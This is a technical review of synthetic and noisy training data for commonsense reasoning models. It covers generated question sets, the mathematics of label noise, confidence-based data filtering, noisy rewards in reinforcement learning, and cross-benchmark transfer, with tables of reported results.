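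The study's abstract describes generated data as most effective on benchmarks with little connection to the knowledge bases. That claim is based on T5-3b's lead over earlier systems, which was largest on those benchmarks. RoBERTa-large improved on its own untrained score by 18.9 points on the two benchmarks related to the knowledge bases and by 4.5 points on the three others. Ma and colleagues found almost exactly the same pattern. T5-3b's gains cannot be compared this way, because it scored at about chance level before it had learned the "true" or "false" format.

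### Newer versions of the method

Researchers have kept using this method with better models and larger question sets. Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, list average scores on the same five benchmarks for DeBERTa-v3-large, a model with 443 million parameters.

| DeBERTa-v3-large | Average | WinoGrande |
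|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| ATOMIC questions, Ma and colleagues' method | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| CAR, which adds more general versions of ATOMIC's triples | 73.9% | 78.2% |
| CANDLE, which adds triples written by a large language model | 75.1% | 78.3% |
| Imagine, which adds pictures | 77.9% | 79.3% |
| Each benchmark's own training set | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| People | 91.2% | 94.1% |

The jump from 45.6% to 71.8% overstates what the model learned. Before fine-tuning, DeBERTa was close to chance on most of the benchmarks, probably because it was pre-trained to spot replaced words rather than predict hidden ones, so the usual scoring method could reveal little of what it knew. The comparison with RoBERTa-large is more useful. After training on ATOMIC questions, RoBERTa-large scored 59.6% on WinoGrande and DeBERTa scored 76.0%. Both models were trained on the same facts, so the extra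 16 points must come from the models themselves, most likely from better pre-training. The generated questions apparently taught DeBERTa how to apply knowledge it already had.

Imagine, Park and colleagues' own system, generates a picture for each question and combines a score for the text with a score for how well the picture fits each answer. Its 77.9% reflects more than generated data, because more than half of its 849,000 training questions come from two datasets that people annotated, and the researchers chose the best weighting of text and picture separately for each benchmark. Trained only on the questions from ATOMIC, the system averaged 74.7%. The last 1.3 points came from filtering out implausible question-answer pairs.

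Park and colleagues also report that Imagine beats GPT-4, which they list at 65.0%. That figure is a poor measure of GPT-4. It matches the results of an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 judged each answer separately as true or false. When GPT-4 marked more than one answer true, the researchers picked one of those at random. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show whether Imagine beats current models.

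### Vera: generated statements followed by human-written questions

The GPT-4 experiment comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VERA*, who built a model that reads a statement and estimates how plausible it is on a scale from 0 to 1. The main version uses the part of T5 that reads text, with about 5 billion parameters. The training had two stages:

1. The model learned from about 6 million statements based on two knowledge bases, a later version of ATOMIC and a collection of general statements called GenericsKB. For each true statement, a program made three false ones by putting in random subjects from elsewhere in the knowledge base.
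2. The model learned from about 400,000 statements based on 19 existing datasets, mostly question-answering benchmarks. A program joined each question to its right and wrong answers. For nine of the datasets, a small language model supplied extra wrong answers.

Vera answers a multiple-choice question by scoring the statement for each option and picking the option with the highest score. Liu and colleagues tested it on benchmarks whose training questions it had been trained on and on others left out of its training.

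| Model | 17 benchmarks seen in training | 5 unseen, similar tasks | 7 unseen, less similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 85.5% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 79.5% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.4% | 71.0% | 78.9% |

The groups contain different benchmarks, so we can't compare scores across columns. Vera did best in each column, and it led Flan-T5 by 6 points on the seen benchmarks and about 4 on the unseen ones. That suggests its training carried over to questions from other datasets. Vera got 94.5% on one of the unseen tests, the 273-item Winograd Schema Challenge, but the second stage of its training had included 40,000 similar questions from WinoGrande's training set.

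Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the knowledge-base stage, and its accuracy fell on all three groups of benchmarks. They found that training in two stages worked better than training on either source alone or on a mixture of the two. So generated statements can help even when a model also learns from a lot of human-written material. Leaving out the knowledge-base stage also halves the number of training steps, which could explain some of the drop. But the second stage already went through its data about 16 times, so more repetition would probably not have prevented the drop.

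The human-written questions seem to matter more. Park and colleagues list a model with Vera's design that apparently trained on ATOMIC alone. It scored 71.2% on aNLI, compared with 83.9% for the full Vera. Neither model had trained on aNLI's questions.

Vera's weaknesses resemble the ones that RICA tests for. Liu and colleagues warn that it is "not very robust" when a statement is paraphrased or negated. They also print nine false statements by ChatGPT, each with a corrected version. Vera classified seven of the nine pairs correctly. It got both statements wrong in the other two pairs, which differed only in "possible" versus "impossible". For example, it classified the statement that drawing a diagonal in a triangle is possible as true, and the statement that it is impossible as false. Vera may have lacked the relevant geometry, and two pairs are very little evidence.

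### CommonSyn: training sentences written by a language model

Generated data can also outperform human-written data, at least when the task is to write sentences. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026) worked with CommonGen, a dataset in which a model receives three to five words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch", and has to write a sensible sentence containing all of them. It has 67,000 human-written training sentences. The researchers generated an alternative, CommonSyn, with 83,000.

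They took two words from a CommonGen training example and had the language model Qwen2.5-72B add one to three more. The model then wrote up to 12 sentences for each set of words, using three prompts. A program removed sentences that left out any of the words, and a second language model rated the rest for plausibility. The program then selected plausible sentences that differed from one another.

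The researchers fine-tuned 11 models on each dataset. GPT-4o compared the models' sentences with human-written ones, without being told which was which. The quality score is the share of sentences that GPT-4o rated at least as good as the human-written one, multiplied by the share that contained all the required words. These are the scores for the six best models.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Human-written sentences | CommonSyn |
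|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.1 | 27.2 | 44.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 39.6 | 28.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 43.4 | 35.8 | 49.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 25.3 | 26.1 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 40.6 | 33.8 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 27.7 | 38.5 | 52.5 |

Training on CommonSyn gave the best result for all six models, and their sentences were more varied in meaning than those from models trained on the human-written set. Training on the human-written set lowered quality for three of the six models. One model trained on that set wrote "Dog throws the Frisbee for another dog to catch."

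Human authorship itself may not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues describe CommonGen's training set as containing near-duplicates and incomplete sentences, and most of its word sets have only one sentence. CommonSyn also drew on human work, since its starting words and prompt examples came from CommonGen. The language model that wrote CommonSyn was larger than any model trained on it. GPT-4o's judgments may also be biased towards sentences that another language model would write, although human judges agreed with them 81.6% of the time.

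The researchers tested Llama 3.1 on three other writing tasks and three question-answering benchmarks to see whether the benefit carried over. The writing tasks were explaining why a statement is false (ComVE), suggesting what happened between two events (α-NLG) and finishing a story (ROCStories). The score for each writing task is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o rated at least as good as a human's.

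| Test | No fine-tuning | Human-written sentences | CommonSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 75.3% | 41.7% | 78.9% |
| α-NLG | 54.6% | 25.9% | 61.1% |
| ROCStories | 87.2% | 43.0% | 88.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.3% | 53.6% | 70.8% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 51.8% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| PIQA | 69.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% |

Scores on other writing tasks improved by only 1 to 7 points. The large losses from training on the human-written data seem to be partly due to style. When asked to explain why sugar doesn't make coffee sour, the model trained on that data wrote "The image shows sugar is added to make coffee sour," as if it were describing a photograph.

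Training on CommonSyn barely changed the average score on the question-answering benchmarks (63.8% before and 63.7% after). The gain on CommonsenseQA amounts to about six questions, and the gain on PIQA is within sampling error. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the human-written data did much better than CommonSyn. However, the untrained model's score of 51.8% is exactly what a model would get on the development set by always answering "no", according to Liu and colleagues' counts. The untrained model may have been doing little more than that, so its small loss after training on CommonSyn could reflect a shift towards "yes" rather than a loss of knowledge.

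### How these gains fit with RICA's result

RoBERTa-large gained 22 points on CommonsenseQA but at most 4.2 on RICA's human-curated test, from 49.7% to 53.9%. The gain on WinoGrande, the most similar of the five benchmarks to RICA, was 3.4 points. Both RICA and WinoGrande contain closely matched sentences with opposite answers, so word association helps little. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on this kind of test, and they differ most on benchmarks where the wrong answers are easier to tell apart from the right one.

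Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large was 25 points above chance on CommonsenseQA and 7.5 points above chance on WinoGrande, but at chance on RICA, where it strongly preferred words like "more". On the first two benchmarks, the scores it gave to answers already reflected some relevant knowledge, which practice in ranking could build on. If generated questions mainly teach a model to use what it knows, they will help less on a benchmark like RICA, where its initial scores contain so little useful information.

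Overlap with the training data also helped scores on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, which draw on the same knowledge bases as Ma and colleagues' questions. Zhou and colleagues used ConceptNet and ATOMIC too, but their human-curated test covers a very different mix of subjects from their generated statements.

Ma and colleagues used templates to make test questions look more like the training questions. For example, they turned SocialIQA's "What will X want to do next?" into "as a result, X wanted to", which is how many of the ATOMIC questions end. By contrast, RICA's annotators deliberately worded their sentences differently from the training sentences, so their test includes the difficulty of unfamiliar wording, which Ma and colleagues' templates partly removed.

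The 692,000 questions also cover many more subjects and relations than RICA's main training set. Variety of subject alone was not enough, because training on 17,000 unverified axioms didn't help much on RICA's human-curated test either. Neither group tested a model trained on Ma and colleagues' questions on RICA, or a model trained on RICA on CommonsenseQA. Running both tests could separate the effect of the training from that of the test.

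## How much noisy training labels matter

Training on Ma and colleagues' generated questions raised scores on human-written benchmarks, even though people disagreed with about a fifth of the dataset's answers. RICA's generated statements seem to have had far fewer wrong labels, yet models trained on them stayed near 50% on the human-curated test. The share of wrong labels alone therefore doesn't predict whether a generated dataset will help. Whether the errors are random or follow a pattern matters more, because a model can learn a pattern.

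### Four kinds of noise

A generator can spoil a training example in several ways. The last two examples below come from *QADYNAMICS* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a filter for Ma and colleagues' questions.

| Kind of noise | Example | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random flip | A worker clicks on the wrong one of two statements | Weakens the training signal without favouring any particular wrong rule |
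| Systematic error | A program assumes that places nearer the equator are hotter, so it labels La Paz, high in the Andes, as hotter than Cairo | Teaches a false rule |
| Distractor that is also correct | Watching a movie may lead to "inspiration", and "being cultured" counts as wrong | Penalises the model for something it knows |
| Ungrammatical or ambiguous item | "Jamie decides to make some. Jamie is seen as" | Teaches little, because no option clearly fits |

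The rule about the equator is one that RICA's program used, though La Paz and Cairo are only an illustration.

### Why random flips do limited harm

Suppose that every question has two options and that each label has the same chance p of being wrong, whatever the question is about. A model with true accuracy a agrees with the labels in two situations. Either the model and the label are both right, which happens a(1 − p) of the time, or they are both wrong, which happens (1 − a)p of the time. Its measured accuracy is therefore:

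a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = p + (1 − 2p)a

When p is below one half, 1 − 2p is positive, so a model with higher true accuracy also has higher measured accuracy. The same classifier is therefore best on both noisy and clean labels. At exactly one half, every model scores 50%, and above one half, the worst model gets the highest score. With three options, as in Ma and colleagues' questions, the limit rises to two-thirds, provided that wrong labels are spread equally across the wrong options.

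Random label flips still slow learning. Flipping each label with probability p multiplies the measured difference between a better and a worse model by 1 − 2p, so telling them apart takes roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many examples.

| Share of labels flipped | Measured accuracy of a perfect model | Measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time | Examples needed, compared with clean labels |
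|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 78% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 90% | 74% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 60% | 56% | 25 times |

The formula identifies the classifier that agrees best with the labels overall, but training may not find it. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters can memorise individual wrong labels instead. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which networks learned the general pattern first and memorised the wrong labels later. Stopping training early can therefore limit this memorisation.

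### Why systematic errors are worse

The one-half limit applies to each type of question separately. Suppose 3% of a dataset's labels are wrong, all on one type of question that the program always labels backwards. A model that answers every question correctly agrees with 97% of the labels, while a model that has learned the program's mistake agrees with all of them. Training therefore favours the mistaken model, and more data from the same program strengthens this effect. The mistaken model also scores higher on held-out questions from that program, so testing on them won't reveal the error.

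RICA's design would multiply such errors. Each axiom has six statements, and each statement is used with five pairs of names, so a false axiom that the crowd workers missed would produce 30 wrong examples, all consistent with one another.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues found BERT was robust to artificial label noise but performed much worse when the errors were realistic and depended on the content of the example.

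The effects of distractors that are also correct partly cancel out if an answer such as "inspiration" is marked correct in some questions and wrong in similar ones. But they don't cancel out if a selection method favours questions with these distractors, as adversarial filtering did with Ma and colleagues' ATOMIC questions.

### Label errors in RICA

The crowd workers who checked 10,000 of RICA's generated statements reversed about 300 labels, or 3%. About 2,500 statements needed a second round because the first two workers disagreed.

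The 3% is a rough estimate of the error rate. Workers had to choose between a statement and its opposite, so they could not mark an axiom as making no sense either way. Some of the reversals may also have been workers' mistakes. If each worker independently chose wrongly on 15% of the pairs, two workers would disagree on about a quarter of them and agree on the wrong statement in about 2%. The agreement figures are not quite consistent either. If two workers disagree on a quarter of their two-way choices, Fleiss' kappa can't be higher than 0.50, but Zhou and colleagues report 0.72 for the first round.

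Even if the estimate is off by a few points, wrong training labels can't be the main reason the models failed on the human-curated test, because RoBERTa-large scored only 51.7% on it after training on the corrected labels. Errors in the test can't explain the failure either. By the formula above, a model with a true accuracy of 87% would score 51.7% only if about 48% of the test labels were wrong, but people agreed with more than 90% of the labels in a sample from the two tests.

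RoBERTa-large scored 78.1% on the human-verified test after training on the 100,000 unverified statements, compared with 87.0% after training on the other set. Noise is a more plausible explanation for this gap, but the two training sets also contain different axioms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

The number of name pairs used with each statement may matter even more. With one pair per verified statement instead of five, RoBERTa-large got 79.1%, almost the same as with the unverified set, which also seems to have used each statement once. Most of the nine-point difference could therefore come from repeating statements with different names. But the unverified set had 12 times as many statements and still gave no better result, so its labels may have done some harm. BERT-large did worse with the unverified set, scoring 46.1% compared with 61.0% for verified statements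 with one pair of names.

GPT-2 scored below chance after training on the unverified set. Random flips in 3% of the labels can't explain this, because a model trained on those labels would still do better by choosing the right answers.

One could test the effect of label noise directly by training the same model separately on the original and the corrected labels for the 8,000 verified statements. Zhou and colleagues had both sets of labels but report results only for the corrected ones.

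### Finding doubtful labels from a model's training history

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers also look for signs of error in how a model learns. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained RoBERTa-large on several datasets and recorded the probability it gave to each example's stored label after every epoch, or full pass through the data. They summarised these probabilities with two numbers:

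confidence: μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

variability: σᵢ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − μᵢ)²]

Here E is the number of epochs, xᵢ is the example, yᵢ is its stored label and pₑ is the model's probability after epoch e. Confidence is the average probability, and variability is how much the probability changes during training.

Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability. Ambiguous examples have high variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence throughout training, often because they are mislabelled and the rest of the data teaches the model something that contradicts the label. For example, one WinoGrande sentence says that Jason got into a deep financial hole, unlike Joel, because one of them managed their fortune poorly. The dataset gives the answer as Joel, but it should be Jason.

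The researchers then trained new models on different thirds of WinoGrande's training questions. They tested these models on WinoGrande's validation questions and on the expert-written Winograd Schema Challenge.

| Training questions | WinoGrande | Winograd challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9% | 87.2% |
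| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the low-confidence third gave better results on both tests than training on a random third, although the low-confidence third should contain more wrong labels. WinoGrande probably had few wrong labels, since crowd workers had checked its questions. The gains on WinoGrande are fairly convincing. On the 273 challenge items, training on the most variable third gave only about four more correct answers than training on the full set, which is within sampling error.

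Easy examples can also help training. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous questions, less than a quarter of the data, it failed to learn the task. Replacing some of those questions with easy ones fixed this. A lack of easy questions may also explain why RoBERTa did no better than chance after training on only the filtered WinoGrande questions.

### Cleaning Ma and colleagues' questions

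Shi and colleagues adapted this method to generated questions with three options. A single confidence value for each question is not enough here, because one distractor may be absurd and the other may be correct. Their method therefore rates every option:

1. Train RoBERTa-large on the generated questions and save several checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training.
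2. At each checkpoint, score every option as Ma and colleagues did, but with the sign reversed, so that a lower score S means a more plausible option.
3. Convert the scores into the model's confidence that the stored answer is right and that each distractor is wrong, and average these values over the checkpoints.
4. Drop the distractor that the model is most confident is wrong, because it is too easy.
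5. Remove questions whose stored answer has very low confidence, because they are probably mislabelled.
6. Remove questions in which a distractor scores about as well as the stored answer, because both are probably correct.
7. Keep the half of the questions with the lowest overall confidence, and train a new model on them.

The two confidence values in the third step are:

C(stored answer) = e^(−S₁) / (e^(−S₁) + e^(−Sⱼ))

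C(distractor i) = 1 − e^(−Sᵢ) / Σₖ e^(−Sₖ)

S₁ is the score of the stored answer, Sⱼ is the score of the easier distractor, and the sum runs over all the options. The first formula leaves out the harder distractor because it is more likely to also be a correct answer.

In the question about watching a movie, the distractor "wood to burn" had a confidence of 1.00, so the model easily classified it as wrong. The distractor "being cultured" had 0.51 and was probably also a correct answer, because a distractor gets a value near 0.5 when it scores about as well as the stored answer and the third option scores far worse.

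The final model was DeBERTa-v3-large. These are its average scores on the five human-written benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used.

| Training questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.6% |
| Random third | 72.7% |
| All | 73.0% |
| Low-confidence half, without the easiest distractors | 74.5% |
| The same, without questions that seemed mislabelled | 75.3% |
| The same, without questions that seemed to have a correct distractor | 75.6% |
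| The same, with both kinds removed | 76.0% |
| Each benchmark's own training set | 84.0% |

Shi and colleagues describe the best selection as 33% of the data. It contains about half of the questions, each with two of its three options, so it is not directly comparable with a random third of the questions.

The full method gained 3.0 points over training on everything, about half from removing doubtful questions and half from making the remaining ones harder. If we treat the averages as separate samples, the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 0.7 points, so the total gain is clear but the 1.5 points from cleaning are less certain. In two other comparisons, cleaning added 1.2 and 1.4 points, but these used the same test questions. Training on a random half of the questions gave only 69.8%, less than training on a random third, so the choice of training sample can also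 matter.

Shi and colleagues' published counts of removed questions need correcting. The paper lists 6,465 questions as mislabelled (0.94%) and 26,320 as having a correct distractor (3.80%), out of a total of 345,775. These percentages only fit a total of about 691,550, which is twice as large and matches the 692,000 questions in Ma and colleagues' set. The combined count of 32,875 also seems to have two digits swapped, because the two counts add up to 32,785. That sum is 4.74% of the larger total, which matches the listed percentage, so the method flagged about one in 21 questions.

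Five graduate students who specialised in machine common sense checked samples of 100 questions.

| Questions | Plausible | Wrong stored answer | Distractor also correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated questions | 80% | 18% | 30% |
| Removed as mislabelled | 18% | 70% | 35% |
| Removed for a correct distractor | 55% | 36% | 52% |

The method was good at finding bad questions but removed too few to clean the dataset. If 18% of the questions have a wrong answer, there are about 124,000 such questions, and the two removal steps caught only about 14,000 of them. DeBERTa reached 76.0% even though most of the errors were probably still in the pool of questions.

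This kind of filter is also unlikely to catch systematic errors. If a program reverses the labels on a whole type of question, the model learns the mistake and becomes confident in the wrong labels.

### Filtering facts with a critic

Another approach is to check the facts before turning them into questions. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write a new version of ATOMIC. Given sample entries, GPT-3 produced 165,000 events and ten inferences per event for each of seven relations. Removing duplicates and broken entries left 6.46 million triples. The researchers estimated the cost at about $6,000, compared with about $40,000 for 609,000 human-written triples.

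They then trained a critic, a classifier that learns from human judgments whether a triple is correct. In their notation, the filtered collection follows this distribution:

P(x) ∝ P_L(x | prompt) · A(x)

P_L is the probability that GPT-3 writes triple x, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the triple and 0 otherwise. Stricter filtering left fewer triples, but a small model trained on them produced better inferences than one trained on the unfiltered set. Because the critic learns from people, it can in principle detect systematic errors that would not be visible in a model's training history.

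Better facts helped much less with answering questions. In one experiment, *CAR* (2023) used Ma and colleagues' method to turn GPT-3's triples into questions, with several levels of filtering, and tested the trained models on the same five benchmarks. Even strict filtering brought only marginal improvements, and the main DeBERTa result used a threshold of zero, which probably means no filtering. This may be because a model can learn to rank answers from imperfect facts, whereas West and colleagues judged their model on the facts it produced, where errors in the training data could show up directly.

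### Newer studies of common sense and other tasks

Most studies of label noise from 2025 and 2026 tested mathematics or general language tasks, but Dutta, Mukherjee and Ghosal (2025) tested common sense in *NLKI*, using questions about photographs. They checked 1,000 training examples from one of their datasets, CRIC, and found 180 wrong labels. In another, AOKVQA, three raters agreed that nearly 90 of 1,000 answers were wrong or ambiguous.

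They then trained three small models, each with fewer than 240 million parameters, with a loss designed to limit the effect of wrong labels:

L = 0.1 · (−log p) + 4(1 − p)

The ordinary loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the stored answer. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a wrong label that the model gives almost no probability has a very strong effect on training. The new loss gives −log p a small weight and adds a second term that never exceeds 4.

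On CRIC, the new loss raised accuracy by 2.0 to 2.8 points, a clear gain on 76,000 test questions. Noise-resistant losses also raised the scores of two of the three models on AOKVQA by about 5 points but did not help the other. On a third dataset, which had few wrong labels, the ordinary loss worked best. This suggests that noise was lowering the models' accuracy, although two models gained more on AOKVQA, which had fewer errors than CRIC. The training and test questions came from the same datasets, so the gains may not carry over to other tests of common sense.

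*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares wrong labels with badly written inputs in sentiment classification, reading comprehension and translation. The table shows accuracy on clean test reviews in the sentiment task, where chance is 50%.

| Model | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 40% of labels flipped | 40% with typos | 40% with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
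| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 57.7% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered scores by at most 4 points, but flipping 40% lowered them much more. That fits the earlier calculation that the amount of data needed rises steeply as p approaches one half. The results are somewhat erratic, since Llama 2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped (95.1%) than with clean data.

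Typos and grammar errors made almost no difference. Ungrammatical generated questions may therefore do less harm than wrong answers, as long as their meaning is clear. The grammar errors in this experiment were mild, such as "is" for "are", so we can't infer from them how much harm questions do when they are too vague to answer, like MaskedWiki's unsolvable passages.

### Wrong answers in reasoning data

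Newer models often learn from worked solutions, which can contain correct steps even when the final answer is wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on solutions to mathematics, number-puzzle and programming problems. For the two mathematics datasets below, they compared human-written solutions, a larger model's solutions with right final answers, and that model's solutions with wrong final answers. The table gives the best accuracy that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached during training.

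| Test | Human-written solutions | Model-written, right answer | Model-written, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 23% | 19% |

On GSM8K, training on model-written solutions with wrong answers worked much better than training on correct human-written ones. The two-point difference on MATH is within sampling error for its 500 test questions. The researchers give two reasons for these results: model-written text is closer to what the trained model would write itself, and many of the wrong solutions contain mostly valid steps. Of ten wrong solutions sampled from the larger model, six had only minor problems.

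Correct reasoning still mattered. Accuracy fell from 23% to 18% when the researchers replaced a quarter of the good MATH solutions with thoroughly flawed ones, and to 14% when they replaced half. When they replaced all of them, it fell to 8%, below the 12% the model had scored before fine-tuning.

Other studies use reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the stored one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, show why the effect of a wrong stored answer depends on whether the model would ever give that answer. The training adjusts the model according to each solution's advantage:

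A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the solution's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the stored answer is wrong and no solution reaches it, every reward is zero and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing from the problem, including the wrong answer. If some solutions reach the wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely.

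The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. One set of runs used wrong answers that the model was unlikely to give, and the other used the model's own mistakes. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and academic knowledge.

| Share of wrong answers | Mathematics, unlikely answers | Mathematics, model's own mistakes | Science and academic, unlikely answers | Science and academic, model's own mistakes |
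|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Before training, the model scored 24.8% on mathematics and 27.7% on the other tests. It still improved a lot when 90% of the stored answers were wrong answers it was unlikely to give, presumably by learning from the 80 problems with correct answers. When 90% were its own mistakes, it scored slightly worse than before training.

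Yang and colleagues also found that the model's most common answer was often correct even when the stored one was wrong. If the model's answer had been the most common for most of training and was becoming more frequent, they replaced the stored answer with it. When half the stored answers had been replaced by the model's own mistakes, this correction raised the mathematics average from 35.5% to 41.9%.

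Researchers disagree about how much noise this kind of training can tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most results with up to 30% wrong answers stayed close to those with clean data. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems. Llama models also got worse at 50%, and not only on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses in mathematics at 20% to 30% and finds no safe level. With half of the answers wrong, even models trained with improved algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below models given ordinary training on clean data. The two papers' results are partly compatible, because a loss can be measurable but small.

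The program that checks the answers can also reject a correct solution, with probability β, or accept a wrong one, with probability α. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats these two errors separately. Correct solutions earn a reward 1 − β of the time and wrong ones α of the time, so training favours correct solutions on average only if α + β is below 1. When the two rates are equal, each must be below one-half, which is the same limit as for random label flips.

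## Transfer from one commonsense benchmark to another

Models trained on human-written questions also do much worse on other human-written questions. RICA's models may have failed on human-worded statements because a program had written their training data, but a large drop between datasets is not enough to show this.

### Five benchmarks, each tested on the others

Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, trained a publicly available RoBERTa system separately on each of five benchmarks and tested it on all five. Ma and colleagues also used three of these, aNLI, PIQA and SocialIQA, as tests for their generated questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how a short description continues. CycIC covers subjects such as time, places and everyday objects, and a program generated its questions from Cyc, a large database of commonsense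 rules.

| Trained on | Training questions | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 169,654 | 81.9% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 39,905 | 68.1% | 83.5% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 16,113 | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| SocialIQA | 33,410 | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 6,570 | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 81.1% |
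| Chance | – | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |

On every benchmark, the model trained on that benchmark did best. Kejriwal and Shen measured how far the others fell short with a performance loss:

PL = (A_in − A_out) / A_in

A_in is the accuracy of the model trained on the benchmark's own questions, and A_out is the accuracy of a model trained on a different benchmark. The loss ranges from 7% (trained on aNLI, tested on PIQA) to 57% (trained on HellaSwag, tested on CycIC). Kejriwal and Shen concluded that the models "still do not generalize well" and might be relying on biases in the datasets.

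They ran two kinds of significance test. One, a paired t-test, compared two models on the same benchmark's questions, one trained on that benchmark and the other on a different one. All 20 differences were significant at the 99% level. The smallest, 5.4 points on PIQA's 1,838 questions, is more than three standard errors.

Unpaired t-tests each compared one model's scores on two benchmarks. Most of the differences were significant at the 99% level, but for the model trained on HellaSwag, the difference between HellaSwag (83.5%) and aNLI (68.1%) was not significant even at 90%. That can't be right if the test used individual answers, because with 10,042 and 1,532 questions the difference is about 12 standard errors. The unpaired test is also less useful because a model can score differently on two benchmarks just because they have different numbers of options.

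### Subtracting chance

The performance loss ignores chance level. A model that learned nothing useful would still get 50% on PIQA, so its loss there could hardly exceed 34%, while on CycIC it could reach 75%. Measuring only the part of each score above chance removes this difference:

chance-corrected loss = (A_in − A_out) / (A_in − chance)

The corrected loss for the model trained on aNLI and tested on PIQA is 5.4 / 25.6, or 21%. The next table gives the corrected losses, with Kejriwal and Shen's original measure in brackets.

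| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | – | 38% (27%) | 21% (7%) | 55% (31%) | 60% (46%) |
| HellaSwag | 43% (17%) | – | 22% (8%) | 58% (33%) | 75% (57%) |
| PIQA | 44% (17%) | 46% (32%) | – | 59% (34%) | 72% (54%) |
| SocialIQA | 41% (16%) | 39% (28%) | 27% (9%) | – | 50% (37%) |
| CycIC | 60% (23%) | 59% (41%) | 50% (17%) | 63% (36%) | – |

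The correction makes every loss larger and removes some of the differences between benchmarks. On the original measure, models lost an average of 18% on aNLI and 32% on HellaSwag. After the correction, the average losses are 47% on aNLI and 46% on HellaSwag.

Kejriwal and Shen argued that the number of options could not explain their results, because losses were higher on SocialIQA, with three options, than on HellaSwag, with four. That rules out chance as the whole explanation, but the measure still needs to be corrected for chance. They also judged PIQA and SocialIQA to be about equally difficult because the models trained on them scored 75.6% and 76.9%. Those scores are 51% and 65% of the way from chance to a perfect score, so PIQA was harder for these models.

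### Whether the training helped

Kejriwal and Shen did not test RoBERTa before fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether training on one benchmark helped or harmed the model on another. They took the above-chance scores as a sign that the model was "clearly learning 'something'", but it may have had that ability already. Ma and colleagues' scores for RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning give a rough baseline for three of the benchmarks.

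| Test | Untrained | Trained on CycIC | Trained on one of the other three | Trained on its own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 65.5% | 62.8% | 68.0–68.8% | 81.9% |
| PIQA | 67.6% | 62.8% | 68.7–70.2% | 75.6% |
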